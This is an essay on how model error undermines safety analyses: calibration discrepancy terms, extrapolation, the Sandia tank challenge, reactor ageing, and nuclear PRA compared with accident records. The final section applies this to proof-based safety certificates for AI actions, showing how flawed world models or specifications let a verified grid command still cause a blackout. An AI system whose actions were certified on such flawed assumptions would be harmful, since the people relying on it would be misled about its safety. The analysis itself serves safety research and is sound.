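Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan examined the consequences in 2014 with an imaginary machine that turns effort into work. O'Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, a talk on the same example, gives figures for it. The model is a straight line:

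work = β × effort

The true efficiency β is 0.65, but the machine loses some work to friction, so in reality

work = 0.65 × effort ÷ (1 + 0.05 × effort)

At low effort the straight line nearly matches the true curve, and β has a physical meaning as the slope of that curve at zero effort. O'Hagan fitted the line to noisy observations without a discrepancy term. The table gives estimates of β, with standard deviations in brackets.

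| Observations | Effort from 0.1 to 2 | Effort from 0.1 to 4 | Effort from 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
| 31 | 0.656 (0.038) | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.529 (0.011) |
| 91 | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |
| Unlimited | 0.605 (0) | 0.565 (0) | 0.529 (0) |

More data make the analyst more certain of a wrong value. In the middle column, the true value is 3 standard deviations from the estimate with 11 observations and more than 6 with 91. The one estimate near 0.65 is close only because of noise, since unlimited data from the same range would give 0.605.

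Predictions outside the tested range fail in the same way. An analyst with 91 observations up to an effort of 4 would predict 0.571 × 6, or about 3.43, for an effort of 6. A range of two standard deviations of β on either side runs from 3.28 to 3.57, which excludes the true value of 3. At an effort of 20, the prediction is 11.4 and the true value is 6.5. Knowing the true efficiency, β = 0.65, would not help, because the straight line would then predict 3.9 at an effort of 6, which is even further off.

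Adding a Gaussian-process discrepancy makes the analyst less overconfident. The range for β becomes much wider and no longer shrinks around a wrong value as data accumulate, but it still misses 0.65. The reason is visible in two ways of splitting the same true curve:

| Effort | True work | Discrepancy if β = 0.65 | Discrepancy if β = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.619 | −0.031 | +0.069 |
| 2 | 1.182 | −0.118 | +0.082 |
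| 4 | 2.167 | −0.433 | −0.033 |

Both columns reproduce the truth exactly. A discrepancy that is zero on average favours small corrections, and at an effort of 4 the wrong efficiency needs a much smaller correction than the right efficiency does.

Predictions with the discrepancy term are good within the data and improve with more observations. Beyond the data, the term returns to zero and leaves only the straight line. O'Hagan found that the prediction at an effort of 6 was still acceptable because its range was wide, but that predictions got worse at higher efforts and extra observations below 4 did not help.

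O'Hagan's other example is an object that heats up and then cools. With 91 observations from the early heating, the fitted model predicts a maximum temperature of 19.4, with a standard deviation of 1.55. The true maximum is 12.2. When the observations include the peak, the prediction improves to 11.85, but the estimate of the initial heating rate, whose true value is 10, worsens from 10.6 to 12.8.

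### What has to come from outside the data

An analyst can separate the parameter from the discrepancy only with further knowledge of the discrepancy. For the simple machine, O'Hagan required the discrepancy to have zero value and zero slope at zero effort and to fall as effort increases, constraints that anyone who knows about friction could justify. O'Hagan concludes that such knowledge improves the chance of finding the right parameter. Extrapolation requires more knowledge, because the analyst must also know how the discrepancy behaves where there are no data.

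Li and Xiong (2022), in *Physical Parameter Calibration*, prove that the parameter becomes identifiable if the analyst fixes the average discrepancy over the tested range in advance. They suggest zero when nothing better is known. For the simple machine with efforts from 0 to 4, that assumption would give an efficiency of about 0.575, no matter how much data there was. The true average discrepancy is about −0.15, and only someone who already understood the friction could supply that number. Li and Xiong accept that different constraints define the parameter differently. Their proof therefore guarantees a unique value, but whether it is the physical value depends on the constraint.

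Expert judgment is one source of such knowledge. mogp-emulator's *Discussion*, a guide to assessing discrepancy, recommends first asking scientists to list the main ways they could improve the model, as independent items if possible. The list gives experts something concrete to judge, but it covers only defects they know about.

Recent work has refined the method without removing this dependence. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) recommends adding a discrepancy term when the errors left after calibration follow a smooth pattern. That pattern can be hard to detect, and O'Hagan notes that it takes a lot of data to see the curve in the simple machine example. *A Framework for the Bayesian Calibration of Complex and Data-Scarce Models* (2026) favours Gaussian processes because analysts need not choose the shape of the discrepancy in advance. That flexibility helps when predicting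 between measurements, but it is a drawback beyond their range because it gives no reason to expect one shape over another.

*Posterior Geometry and Identifiability in Multi-Response Bayesian Calibration* (2026) gives a more favourable result. In a constructed example, calibration without a discrepancy term shifted the parameter to compensate for the model's structural error. When the term was included, most of the probability lay close to the true value. But the example relies on a high correlation, which the paper notes may be optimistic in practice.

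Nuclear TALENT's teaching example, *The ball-drop model*, is closer to O'Hagan's result. A ball falls from a 60-metre tower while instruments record its height, velocity and acceleration. A standard Gaussian process predicts well for times with data, but estimating gravity reliably requires a discrepancy term that includes more knowledge of the physics.

### Quantities that nobody can measure

In the cases so far, engineers measured the quantity of interest, but under different conditions. Often they can't measure it at all. For example, they may record how far a structure moves when they need to know the stress inside it. A discrepancy term fitted to the movements does not show how far off the model's stress prediction is. Engineers could add a separate term for the stress, but they would have no data to fit or test it with. Roy and Oberkampf state that their framework does not cover this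 case either.

Oliver, Terejanu and colleagues (2014), in *Validating Predictions of Unobserved Quantities*, propose a way to estimate uncertainty in quantities that have not been measured. Most physical models combine well-established laws, such as the conservation of energy, with less reliable submodels of, for example, friction or the strength of a material. If the laws are right, all the error comes from the submodels, so engineers should represent the uncertainty in the submodels instead of adding it to the output. That uncertainty then propagates through the laws to every quantity the model can calculate, whether or not it has been measured.

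This can also turn an extrapolation into an interpolation. Suppose engineers want to know how a new building will respond to a load that no similar building has carried. The submodel for its steel depends on how far each small piece stretches, not on the building's shape. If every piece stays within the range of stretching that laboratories have tested, the engineers are using the submodel inside its validation domain, even though the load is new for this kind of building.

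Oliver and colleagues tried the idea on a simulated weight attached to a spring and a damper, a device that slows movement. The trusted law is Newton's:

mass × acceleration = spring force + damper force

In the submodels, the spring force is proportional to the weight's position and the damper force is proportional to its velocity. In the simulated reality, the damper's fluid changes temperature as the weight moves, which alters its resistance. The task was to predict the maximum velocity of a weight of mass 5 from noisy records of the positions of weights of mass 1 and 2.

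Oliver and colleagues first assumed that both submodels were right and fitted their constants to the data for mass 1. The fit looked precise, with an estimated spring constant of 2.95 against a true value of 3. But the errors at several points were far too large to be measurement noise. Under the fitted model, the probability of a result at least that unlikely was about one in a million or less. They rejected the model for extrapolation, even though its errors were small in absolute terms, because they could not explain the errors and so could not say how large they would be for a heavier mass.

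They then let the damper's resistance vary at random and estimated how much variation the data required. This version was consistent with all the observations for both masses. They still considered it unfit for extrapolation if the engineers did not know why the resistance varied.

But suppose the engineers had noticed that the damper gets warm. A heavier weight loses its energy more slowly, so the fluid's temperature should vary less. The model fitted to mass 1 should then overstate the uncertainty for mass 5. Oliver and colleagues tested this explanation by fitting the data for mass 2 separately. The standard deviation of the resistance fell from 0.041 to 0.023, as expected, so they accepted the prediction for mass 5. The true velocity was well within the predicted range.

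Noticing the heat changes neither the equations nor the data. The extrapolation is justified by a physical explanation that makes a further prediction, which the engineers can test. This is a stronger basis than the straight line in the wind-tunnel example, but the evidence for the method is one simulated system, whose designers knew the true cause, and one comparison between two masses.

The method also depends on engineers judging correctly which parts of the model to trust. Oliver and colleagues describe how a submodel could omit a variable that has no effect in simple laboratory tests. More complex tests might include that variable but measure something the submodel hardly affects, so the omission would go unnoticed until the real application. If the model omits an entire phenomenon, their procedure may give no sign of it. For this reason they value experiments on the complete system,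 although these are expensive and usually few.

### The Sandia challenge

In 2014 Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, set a challenge that combined most of these difficulties. In the scenario, a fictional company owns 450 pressurised storage tanks, one of which failed to meet its safety specification in a routine test but did not break. Participants had to estimate the probability that a tank would fail and advise the company whether to keep using the tanks while it orders replacements.

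*Probability Bounds Analysis Applied to the Sandia Verification and Validation Challenge Problem* (Choudhary, Voyles and colleagues, 2016) describes how little information the challenge participants had. Data came from six tanks. Nobody had measured wall stress, which determines whether a tank fails, so participants had to infer it from other measurements. Measurements of the metal's strength came from ten places on a single tank, the one that had failed the test. The tanks were between 4 and 12 years old, but participants did not know the age of each tank or how much the liquid and the weather had corroded it. The computer model left out the tanks' rounded ends and assumed walls of even thickness.

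Choudhary and colleagues place the available methods on a scale. At one end, analysts use all the data to calibrate the model and then treat it as correct. At the other, they skip calibration and use all the data to measure the model's error. Kennedy and O'Hagan's method lies between these, as does using some of the data for calibration and the rest to measure error.

Choudhary's team, which included Roy and Oberkampf, judged the data too sparse for much calibration. They used intervals for most of what they did not know, measured the model's error with a modified area metric, and extrapolated that error. They concluded that the probability of failure could be as high as 0.0034 and that the tanks were unsafe.

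That figure is the upper edge of a p-box, so 0.0034 is a probability the evidence cannot rule out, not a best estimate. A team that put distributions over the same unknowns would get a single probability, which could be much lower. Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge that their approach gives larger uncertainties than usual, sometimes much larger, and argue that this is right when ignorance is the main problem. The advice to the company therefore depends partly on how the analysts choose to represent ignorance, and more work on the computer model would not settle that choice.

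### Ageing materials in reactors

Nuclear materials require some of the largest extrapolations. Owners want to run existing reactors for 80 years, and used fuel may have to stay in dry storage for hundreds. Neutrons slowly damage the metal of a reactor by knocking its atoms out of place. According to King and colleagues, an experiment with neutrons can take seven years, including the wait until the sample is safe to handle and examine. Researchers therefore also use beams of ions (charged atoms), which can do more damage in five days than a test reactor does in five years.

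To use these results, engineers have to extrapolate twice. First, they need a model that relates ion damage to neutron damage, even though neutrons damage the metal 100 to 1,000 times more slowly and also change its chemical composition. Then they have to extend the model to total doses that no neutron experiment has reached, so they cannot validate it there.

King and colleagues review four approaches. The most common is to calibrate the model and ignore its structural error. Engineers can also add a discrepancy term, but they must then assume it keeps the same form at higher doses. A third option is to extrapolate an area metric, which typically gives a very large uncertainty when they extrapolate far. Finally, they can compare several models built by independent groups, as weather forecasters do for hurricane tracks. This is expensive, and the spread measures only how much the models differ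 from each other, not how far they all are from the truth.

None of these methods accounts for physics missing from the model, such as a mechanism that appears only at high doses or a new interaction between two familiar mechanisms. King and colleagues conclude that extrapolation is more a matter of physics than of statistics. They recommend peer review to establish that a model includes all the relevant physics known at the time. Peer review has the same weakness as consensus models, since reviewers can only check for mechanisms that somebody has thought of.

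They also recommend continually comparing the model with materials in working reactors and correcting it as data arrive. Hurricane forecasters do this successfully, but they learn within days where a storm went. Metal in a reactor provides data only as fast as it ages. Samples placed inside the core, where damage builds up faster than in the reactor vessel wall, can give earlier warning, but engineers again need a model to interpret them because the damage rate is higher.

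## Comparing predicted accident rates with operating experience

Engineers can check a model of ageing metal against samples from a reactor. A whole PRA is much harder to check, because its main result is the frequency of an accident that most plants will never have. Testing that frequency directly means counting accidents, which would take far more operating experience than exists worldwide.

Suppose accidents happen at random at a constant rate per reactor-year, meaning one reactor operating for one year. The probability of seeing none in N reactor-years is

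P(no accidents) = e^(−rate × N)

The probability of no accidents in N reactor-years equals 0.05 when rate × N is about 3. After N reactor-years without an accident, the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate is therefore about 3/N, since any higher rate would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of producing no accidents. Supporting a rate of at most 1 in 100,000 reactor-years at this confidence level takes about 300,000 reactor-years with no accidents, or about 474,000 with one.

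The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reported a world total of 20,551 reactor-years of operation in January 2026, with 415 reactors operating. Those reactors would need more than 700 years to accumulate 300,000 reactor-years. Even if no core had ever melted, the record would support claiming a rate no lower than about 1 in 6,900 reactor-years.

People often claim more than accident-free operating records can support. The 1975 Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) called it significant that about 200 reactor-years had passed without fuel melting. That record gives an upper bound of 1 in 67 per reactor-year, far above the study's own estimate of 1 in 20,000. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, criticizes Indian officials for claiming too much from their country's record. India's 394 reactor-years without a major accident rule out only rates above about 1 in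 130 per reactor-year.

Operating experience can refute a low estimate of a failure rate much faster than it can confirm one. Raju mentions that Boeing expected its 787 batteries to vent smoke once in 10 million flight hours, but they did so twice in 52,000 hours. If Boeing's estimate were correct, the probability of two or more such events in that time would be about 1 in 74,000.

### Counting damaged cores

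Reactor cores have melted often enough to allow a comparison with predicted rates, but analysts disagree about which accidents to count. Raju counts only commercial reactors where a significant amount of fuel melted. By the end of 2012 there had been eight, in 15,247 reactor-years: two at Saint-Laurent in France (1969 and 1980), Three Mile Island in the United States (1979), Chernobyl (1986), Greifswald in East Germany (1989) and three at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan (2011).

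*Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), a report for the NRC, lists estimates published after Fukushima by Cochran, Kaiser, Gallucci, and Lelieveld, Kunkel and Lawrence. The table shows several of these estimates, along with Raju's, beside the American record.

| Analysis | Accidents counted | Fukushima counted as | Rate per reactor-year |
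|---|---|---|---|
| Cochran, 2011 | 11, at any reactor ever connected to a grid | Three | 1 in 1,300 |
| Cochran, 2012 | 6, without the questionable cases | Three | 1 in 2,600 |
| Raju | 8, with significant melting at commercial reactors | Three | 1 in 1,900 |
| Raju, alternative count | 6, by the same rule | One | 1 in 2,500 |
| Kaiser, 2012 | 3, rated 5 or higher on the seven-point international scale | One | 1 in 5,000 |
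| Lelieveld and colleagues, 2012 | 4, rated 7 | Three | 1 in 5,000, after a small downward adjustment |
| American record, from Siu and colleagues | 1 (Three Mile Island) | Not included | 1 in 3,840 |

*Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) counts either three or five events in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years, depending on whether Fukushima is treated as one event or three. Raju calls it incorrect to count Fukushima as one accident, because all three reactors contributed operating years to the total. That is right for an average rate per reactor. But one tsunami caused all three meltdowns, so a statistical test that assumes independent events should count them once. Counting them once instead of three times changes Raju's rate by only a quarter.

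### Raju's test

Raju compares this record with the manufacturers' predictions for three reactor designs on offer to India. Areva calculated a core damage frequency of 7.1 in 10 million for its EPR, and Westinghouse 5.1 in 10 million for its AP1000. The figure for the Russian reactors at Kudankulam was 1 in 10 million.

The test is Bayesian. Raju first treats every possible rate as equally likely and then updates on n accidents in N reactor-years. For a very small predicted rate r, the probability that the true rate is no higher than r is approximately

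(r × N)^(n+1) ÷ (n+1)!

If every reactor had been as safe as Areva's figure for the EPR implies, the expected number of core-damage accidents worldwide by 2012 would be r × N = 0.0108. The formula then gives a probability of about 5 in 10^24 for eight accidents, or 3 in 10^18 if Fukushima is counted once. Raju also considers the case where safety improved exponentially with experience, by up to a factor of 50 since the first commercial reactors. With Fukushima counted once, the probability is still only about 1 in 100 billion.

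Raju doesn't treat these numbers as precise, and a different starting assumption would do little to make the predictions more credible. The argument's weak point is that none of the accidents happened at an EPR or an AP1000. The result also depends heavily on the limit Raju places on improvement. On Raju's exponential curve, the accident rate would have to fall about 6,500-fold to fit both the historical average and Areva's figure, so limiting the improvement to 50-fold nearly excludes that figure in advance. A 6,500-fold improvement is hard to believe, but whether a new design achieves it is an engineering question that accidents at old reactors cannot settle.

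Raju also cites foreign suppliers' refusal to accept liability as evidence against the predicted accident rate. Indian law capped compensation at about 25 billion rupees per accident, so at 1 accident in 10 million years, insuring a reactor for that sum should cost around 2,500 rupees a year. The refusal is weaker evidence than it looks, because Raju also notes that a future government could ignore the cap, and some estimates put the damage from Fukushima at 200 billion dollars. A company might reasonably refuse even a tiny chance of having to pay that much.

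A fairer comparison uses PRAs of plants that resemble those in the record. Siu and colleagues collected recent PRA results for 61 American reactors. The estimated accident rates range from 4 in a million to 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, with a mean of about 5 in 100,000. Over 3,840 reactor-years, that mean predicts 0.19 accidents and about a 17 per cent chance of at least one. One happened, so the American record is only a weak test of the PRAs. For all the world's reactors up to 2012, the same mean predicts 0.76 accidents and about a 1 in 7,000 chance of six or more. The world's reactors have therefore almost certainly been more dangerous, on average, than American reactors are according to current PRAs.

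*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) reports that statistical studies have almost universally found that PRA dramatically underestimates the risk. These studies rely heavily on the same few accidents, so they do not confirm the result independently. Wheatley and colleagues improve the statistics by including many smaller accidents, but most of these did not damage a core, so they provide only indirect evidence about core damage frequency.

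### The defenders' replies

In 2013, George Apostolakis, by then an NRC commissioner, started the project that produced Siu and colleagues' report to answer such criticism. Siu and colleagues mainly object that a global average treats all plants as exchangeable, as if they had the same design and operating conditions. Calculated frequencies differ by a factor of about 20 among American boiling-water reactors alone.

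The average reveals little about any one plant, but predictions for individual plants can be added up even if the plants differ. Siu and colleagues do this for the United States and get about 0.005 core-damage accidents a year, or a 5 per cent chance of an accident in ten years. If that figure is right, the probability of two accidents in ten years is about 1 in 800, so two would be strong evidence against the PRAs as a group. The predictions can therefore be tested, although only a large error would show up in a reasonable time.

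Another reply is that plants have changed. American PRAs from the mid-1990s implied about 0.01 accidents a year for 100 reactors, twice the recent figure. Siu and colleagues attribute the fall partly to better plants and partly to better models. The evidence from the accident record is mixed. Scientists for Global Responsibility's *Statistically assessing of the risks of commercial nuclear energy*, which summarises the work of Wheatley and colleagues, notes that the event rate dropped from the 1960s until Chernobyl. Rose and Sweeting (2016) estimate one core-melt accident per 3,704 reactor-years. They found little or no learning from past accidents, depending on the database. They had to use lists compiled by the *Guardian* and by Sovacool, because the IAEA publishes none.

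Plants surely have improved, but dismissing past accidents for that reason restarts the count after every accident. The claimed improvement stays testable only if analysts commit to the new frequency and compare it with later accidents. If they revise the model after each accident and then exclude that accident as obsolete, no number of accidents could contradict the current PRA.

Defenders of a PRA can also say that an accident fell outside its scope. This is a good answer if the analysts wrote down the limits beforehand. A PRA restricted to failures inside the plant can still be accurate for those failures even if a tsunami causes an accident, but nobody should have treated its result as the plant's total risk.

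Siu and colleagues add that PRAs do not make predictions. They compare a PRA with a model of two dice, which makes 7 the most likely total without implying that the next roll will be 7. This is a fair point about the next accident, but ten 12s in a row would be good reason to doubt the model of the dice, and operating experience can cast the same kind of doubt on a PRA's accident frequency.

### What the models left out

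Individual accidents can reveal more than the totals do, because investigators can look for what the model left out. Completeness uncertainty was visible from the start, since WASH-1400 gave no numerical estimate of the core damage frequency from earthquakes, or from fires and floods inside the plant. In March 1975, between the draft and the final version, a cable fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama disabled much of one reactor's emergency cooling. The final study contained only a cursory analysis of the fire. Detailed fire models came later, in industry-sponsored PRAs for the Zion and Indian Point plants. The risk during shutdown took even longer to get attention. Around 1990, a French study showed that it could be comparable to the risk at full power.

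In 1977, the NRC asked a committee led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review WASH-1400. The committee approved of the method but judged that the study had greatly understated its error ranges. The NRC then announced that it did not consider the study's overall risk figures reliable.

The accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979 began with a minor fault, after which a relief valve stuck open and let water out of the reactor. WASH-1400 had partly anticipated this. It had found, contrary to the prevailing view, that small leaks could matter more than the large pipe breaks that plants were designed to survive, and it had drawn attention to human error. But its analysts mostly considered operators who fail to act, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island misread the situation and cut back emergency cooling that was working.

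A similar failure had occurred in 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. A relief valve stuck open and the operators cut back the cooling, but the reactor was at low power and they found the open valve in time. Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied the reactors at both Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island, then urged clearer instructions for operators. Their warning did not reach Three Mile Island before the accident.

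At Fukushima the omission was larger. According to the National Academies report on the accident, Japanese PRAs covered only events that start inside the plant and generally considered one reactor at a time, so they included neither a tsunami nor an accident at three reactors at once. *A PRA Practioner looks at the Great East Japan Earthquake and Tsunami* describes how the earthquake cut off the grid and the tsunami then caused a total loss of power. Earthquake damage to the surrounding infrastructure slowed recovery. Twelve of the site's 13 backup diesel generators failed. Raju calculates that if each had a 0.1 chance of failing in a year, independently of the others, the probability of 12 failing would be about 1 in 100 billion.

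*Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?* (Wortman, Kee and Kannan, 2021) argues that no calculation of core damage frequency can account for the dependence between the events that start accidents and the systems that protect against them, and that the results are therefore too low. Fukushima fits this description, but the argument doesn't hold for every PRA. An analyst can account for the dependence between a large tsunami and the generators, but only if she includes the tsunami in the event tree and sets the generators' failure probability after it close to 1.

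Official inquiries later established that engineers at TEPCO, the plant's owner, had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres, while the plant's defences assumed 5.7. Managers considered the calculation hypothetical and asked for more study. As with the cable fire and the stuck valve, somebody had known that such an accident was possible, but that knowledge had not reached the model or the control room. An outside reviewer who checked only the PRA's arithmetic would have found no error.

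### Testing the parts

Analysts can't test the predicted total accident rate in a reasonable time, so they test its inputs. Pumps and valves fail often enough for analysts to count the failures, and similar ones are close to exchangeable. Siu and colleagues report that NRC studies of operating data found component failure rates generally consistent with those in earlier PRAs. The statistics and the PRAs also agreed reasonably well for four of the five types of whole safety system compared, and data on the fifth were too limited to tell. Early PRAs relied on expert judgment for the frequencies of some initiating events, and those estimates turned out to be too high.

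This is good evidence that analysts get the ordinary parts of the calculation right. It is less surprising for components, because PRAs take component failure rates from operating experience. Accurate failure rates for every valve in a plant also would not reveal that the event tree omits a tsunami.

Accident precursors test more of the model at once. A precursor is an event, or a fault found in time, that removes some of the protection against core damage. In the earlier example of a plant that loses grid power, both diesel generators fail 0.0005 times a year, and the pump seals then fail with probability 0.2. In a fleet of 100 such plants, the double failure should occur about once in 20 years and core damage by this route about once in a century. If the double failure happened every five years, analysts would learn that the model was wrong without waiting for core damage.

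Congress requires the NRC to run a programme of this kind, the Accident Sequence Precursor Program. For each event, analysts use a PRA to calculate the probability that it would have led to core damage (0.2 in the example). Gallucci combined such probabilities with six actual accidents and estimated about 1 core-damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years for American plants at inland sites and 3 per 10,000 for coastal plants worldwide.

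The probability of the remaining step, 0.2, still comes from the model, so any error in it carries over to the precursor estimate. Precursors are perhaps more useful for revealing what analysts did not expect. When a valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, operators responded in a way that few analysts had modelled, a year and a half before the same response contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island.

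### Allowing for unknown causes

Analysts can also put the missing causes into the calculation as a single item. Everett and Dezfuli (2018), in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, propose this for spacecraft. Dezfuli works at NASA, where early PRAs of the Space Shuttle had identified only a small fraction of the risk that later became apparent. Their method adds an event called "unknown causes" to the fault tree, beside the known ones. If known and unknown causes are independent, then

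P(unknown) = (P(total) − P(known)) ÷ (1 − P(known))

Analysts have to estimate the total risk from something other than the PRA, usually experience with similar systems. Everett and Dezfuli note that the failure probability of launch vehicles has historically levelled off at around 1 in 200 per launch, so it would be reasonable to doubt that a new one is safer than 1 in 500. If its PRA gives 1 in 2,000 and we take 1 in 500 as the total, unknown causes contribute about 0.0015, or three-quarters of the risk.

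In practice both inputs are uncertain, so Everett and Dezfuli use probability distributions for them and use the PRA to update the initial belief about the total risk. They also need a distribution for the share of the total risk that the PRA has found, which averages 0.3 in their illustration.

One advantage of an allowance for unknown causes is that successful operation counts as evidence. A hundred launches without a failure make a common unknown cause less likely, whereas they change almost nothing in a standard PRA. The allowance can also vary between subsystems, which shows engineers where to look for problems.

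It is hard to choose which systems count as similar. If the American record of about 3 in 10,000 is taken as the total for a nuclear plant, a PRA result of 5 in 100,000 would cover only a sixth of the risk. But that record contains a single accident, and Siu and colleagues' 90 per cent range for the rate runs from 1 in 100,000 to 8 in 10,000. Defenders would also object that today's plants are not exchangeable with those of 1979. For a system with no closely similar systems, the allowance for unknown causes is little more than a guess, but it is a better guess than assuming they contribute nothing.

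### Protection that does not need a complete model

The NRC requires safety margins and defence in depth (several layers of protection) regardless of what a PRA shows, and Drouin and colleagues describe PRA as a complement to this older approach. Margins and layers can work against accidents that nobody has modelled. A vessel built to withstand more pressure than any calculated accident would produce can also survive an uncalculated one, if the pressure stays within the same limit. A containment building holds back radioactive material regardless of what melted the core. According to figures from Siu and colleagues, about 0.55 terabecquerels of iodine-131 escaped from Three Mile Island, compared with 1.2 million terabecquerels from Chernobyl, which had no comparable containment.

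Layers of protection guard against the unknown only if no single cause can defeat several of them, and judging that also requires a model. According to Raju, General Electric estimated in 1966 that each of three major subsystems would fail once in a hundred years, and multiplied those probabilities to put the chance of a catastrophic failure at one in a million a year. That calculation assumes that the subsystems fail independently. The 13 generators at Fukushima were one layer of protection, and a single wave disabled nearly all of them.

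How much an omission matters also depends on what regulators use the PRA for. PRAs drew attention to accidents in which a plant loses all its alternating-current power, and in 1988 the NRC began requiring plants to withstand this for a specified time. That rule helps whether a storm, a fire or something unforeseen cuts the power. The NRC has also used PRA results to relax requirements, including those for controlling combustible gas in some containments. Omissions matter more when a PRA is used to remove protection, because the missing accident may be one that the protection would have stopped. When a PRA is used to add protection, an omission usually leaves the plant no worse off than before.

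## How model error enters a safety certificate for an AI action

Omissions from the model behind an AI action's safety certificate matter as much as omissions from a PRA that a plant owner uses to relax a requirement, because both documents are used to permit something. A computer can check every step of the certificate's proof, but not the assumptions behind it.

### One command to a power grid

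Suppose three power lines supply a city, and each can carry 400 megawatts (MW). An AI system that runs the grid proposes to switch off the third line for an hour so a crew can repair it. The example is invented, but *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's May 2026 plan for a British research programme, lists grid balancing among the intended uses of safety proofs.

Under the scheme of Dalrymple and colleagues, the command needs a certificate before it is sent. The world model predicts that the city's demand over the next hour will be between 600 and 700 MW and divides it equally between the two remaining lines. The safety specification is that no line carries more than 400 MW. The proof is simple arithmetic, since each line carries at most 700 ÷ 2 = 350 MW. A real proof could be enormous, but a small program can check it, which Dalrymple and colleagues estimate at a few hundred lines of human-written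 code, so nobody has to understand the AI system or how it found the proof.

The proof is correct, and the command could still black out the city.

| What the proof takes as given | How it could be false |
|---|---|
| Demand stays between 600 and 700 MW | A cold evening pushes it to 850 MW |
| The two remaining lines share the load equally | One line takes 60 per cent, or 420 MW at peak |
| Each line can carry 400 MW | Hot, still weather lowers the safe load |
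| Both remaining lines are working now | A faulty sensor reports a dead line as live |
| The command switches off the third line only | Somebody has mislabelled the switches |
| Keeping every line within its rating is safe enough | Lightning disables a second line, and the last one has to carry up to 700 MW |

A wrong rating is a parameter error, and the assumption that the load divides equally is a model-form error. The last row is a specification error, because the specification didn't cover a second failure. An engineer could find any of these errors by studying the grid, but not by rechecking the proof.

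The formal definition has the same gap, because none of its functions takes the real grid as an input. Dalrymple and colleagues define a world model as a function m that takes a state of the world s and an action a and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. A policy π is the AI system's rule for choosing actions. The specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair (π, m), and the verifier computes or estimates that number.

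Model error can also enter through the specification. Ammann describes specifications that limit the probability of harm relative to doing nothing. The world model must also predict what would have happened if the AI system had done nothing. If it wrongly predicts that the third line is about to fail anyway, switching that line off will look harmless by comparison.

### Levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it were built. The grid examples in the table are this report's additions.

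| Level | World model | Example for the grid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions are implicit in the training data | The AI system has learned from records of normal operation |
| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect | A neural network predicts the load on each line |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, which people test by checking that it gives enough credence to models from science | The generator gives high probability to the standard equations for power flow |
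| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models, "fully audited by human domain experts" | Grid engineers review every equation and range |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of physical law | A proof derives the line loads from electromagnetism |
| 5 | None; the specification has to hold in every possible world | The software never sends two switch-off commands within an hour |

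Level 3 is closest to existing engineering practice. Like peer review and consensus models, an expert audit will probably miss an effect that the whole profession overlooks. Fully auditing the models would also be difficult if AI systems write them, as Dalrymple and colleagues suggest they might, because a model of a national grid and its customers could be far too long for anyone to read.

At Level 4, "sound" means that the simpler model allows everything the detailed physical system can do, so a proof that the model never overloads a line also covers the physical system. This would remove much of the uncertainty about model form. But Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough, because safety also depends on the initial conditions. For example, whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics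 alone. In the grid example, electromagnetism determines how two known lines share a load, but not whether somebody replaced part of one line last year.

Level 5 has no world model, so it avoids world-model errors. But its specifications can then cover only what the AI system does, not what happens as a result. For example, it is easy to prove that a suitable program never sends two switch-off commands within an hour, but one command may be enough to cause a blackout.

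Dalrymple and colleagues place models that engineers write by hand, such as those for aircraft controllers, at Level 4 or 5, which seems generous by their own definitions. A hand-written model is easier to understand than a learned one, but it belongs at Level 3 unless somebody has proved that it follows from physical law. A system can also combine models from different levels, such as rigorous models of its sensors and weaker models of the people it deals with. Its guarantee then depends on the weaker models wherever people affect the outcome.

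### An error rate per step

Dalrymple and colleagues reply to doubts about accuracy that the guarantee can include the model's own unreliability. In their simplest example, a policy provably meets the specification for n steps according to the world model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The policy should then be safe in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n

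This formula needs a particular reading of ε. The probability that the model is right throughout is a product:

P(right at every step) = P(right at step 1) × P(right at step 2, given right at step 1) × ...

Each factor is at least 1 − ε only if ε limits the chance of an error at that step given that there has been none so far. If ε limits only the overall chance of an error at each step, the guarantee falls to

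1 − n × ε

Suppose a coin toss decides whether a model fails at step 1 or step 2. Each step has a 50 per cent chance of error, so the first formula gives a 25 per cent chance of safety. But the model is certain to fail at one of the steps, so the true chance of safety is zero, which matches the lower bound from the second formula.

The two versions differ little when n × ε is small. For a million steps, they give:

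| ε | (1 − ε)^n | 1 − n × ε |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 37% | 0% |
| 1 in 10 million | 90.5% | 90% |
| 1 in a billion | 99.9% | 99.9% |

A controller that acts once a second takes a million steps in less than 12 days. Certifying shorter periods, as Dalrymple and colleagues also propose, raises the probability of safety for each period. If ε is 1 in a million per step, an hour of operation is safe with probability 99.6 per cent. But over 278 such hours in a row, which contain the same million steps, the probability falls to 37 per cent unless somebody checks or corrects the model in between.

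Both formulas suit intermittent errors, such as occasional sensor misreadings, but errors of model form tend to persist. Suppose the model is perfect except for a 1 in 1,000 chance that the lines do not share the load as it assumes. The model is then right at every step with probability 99.9 per cent. But the chance of an error at the first step is 1 in 1,000, so ε must be at least 0.001, and for a million steps (1 − 0.001)^n is practically zero. The bound is valid but useless, because it treats one persistent error as a million separate chances of failure.

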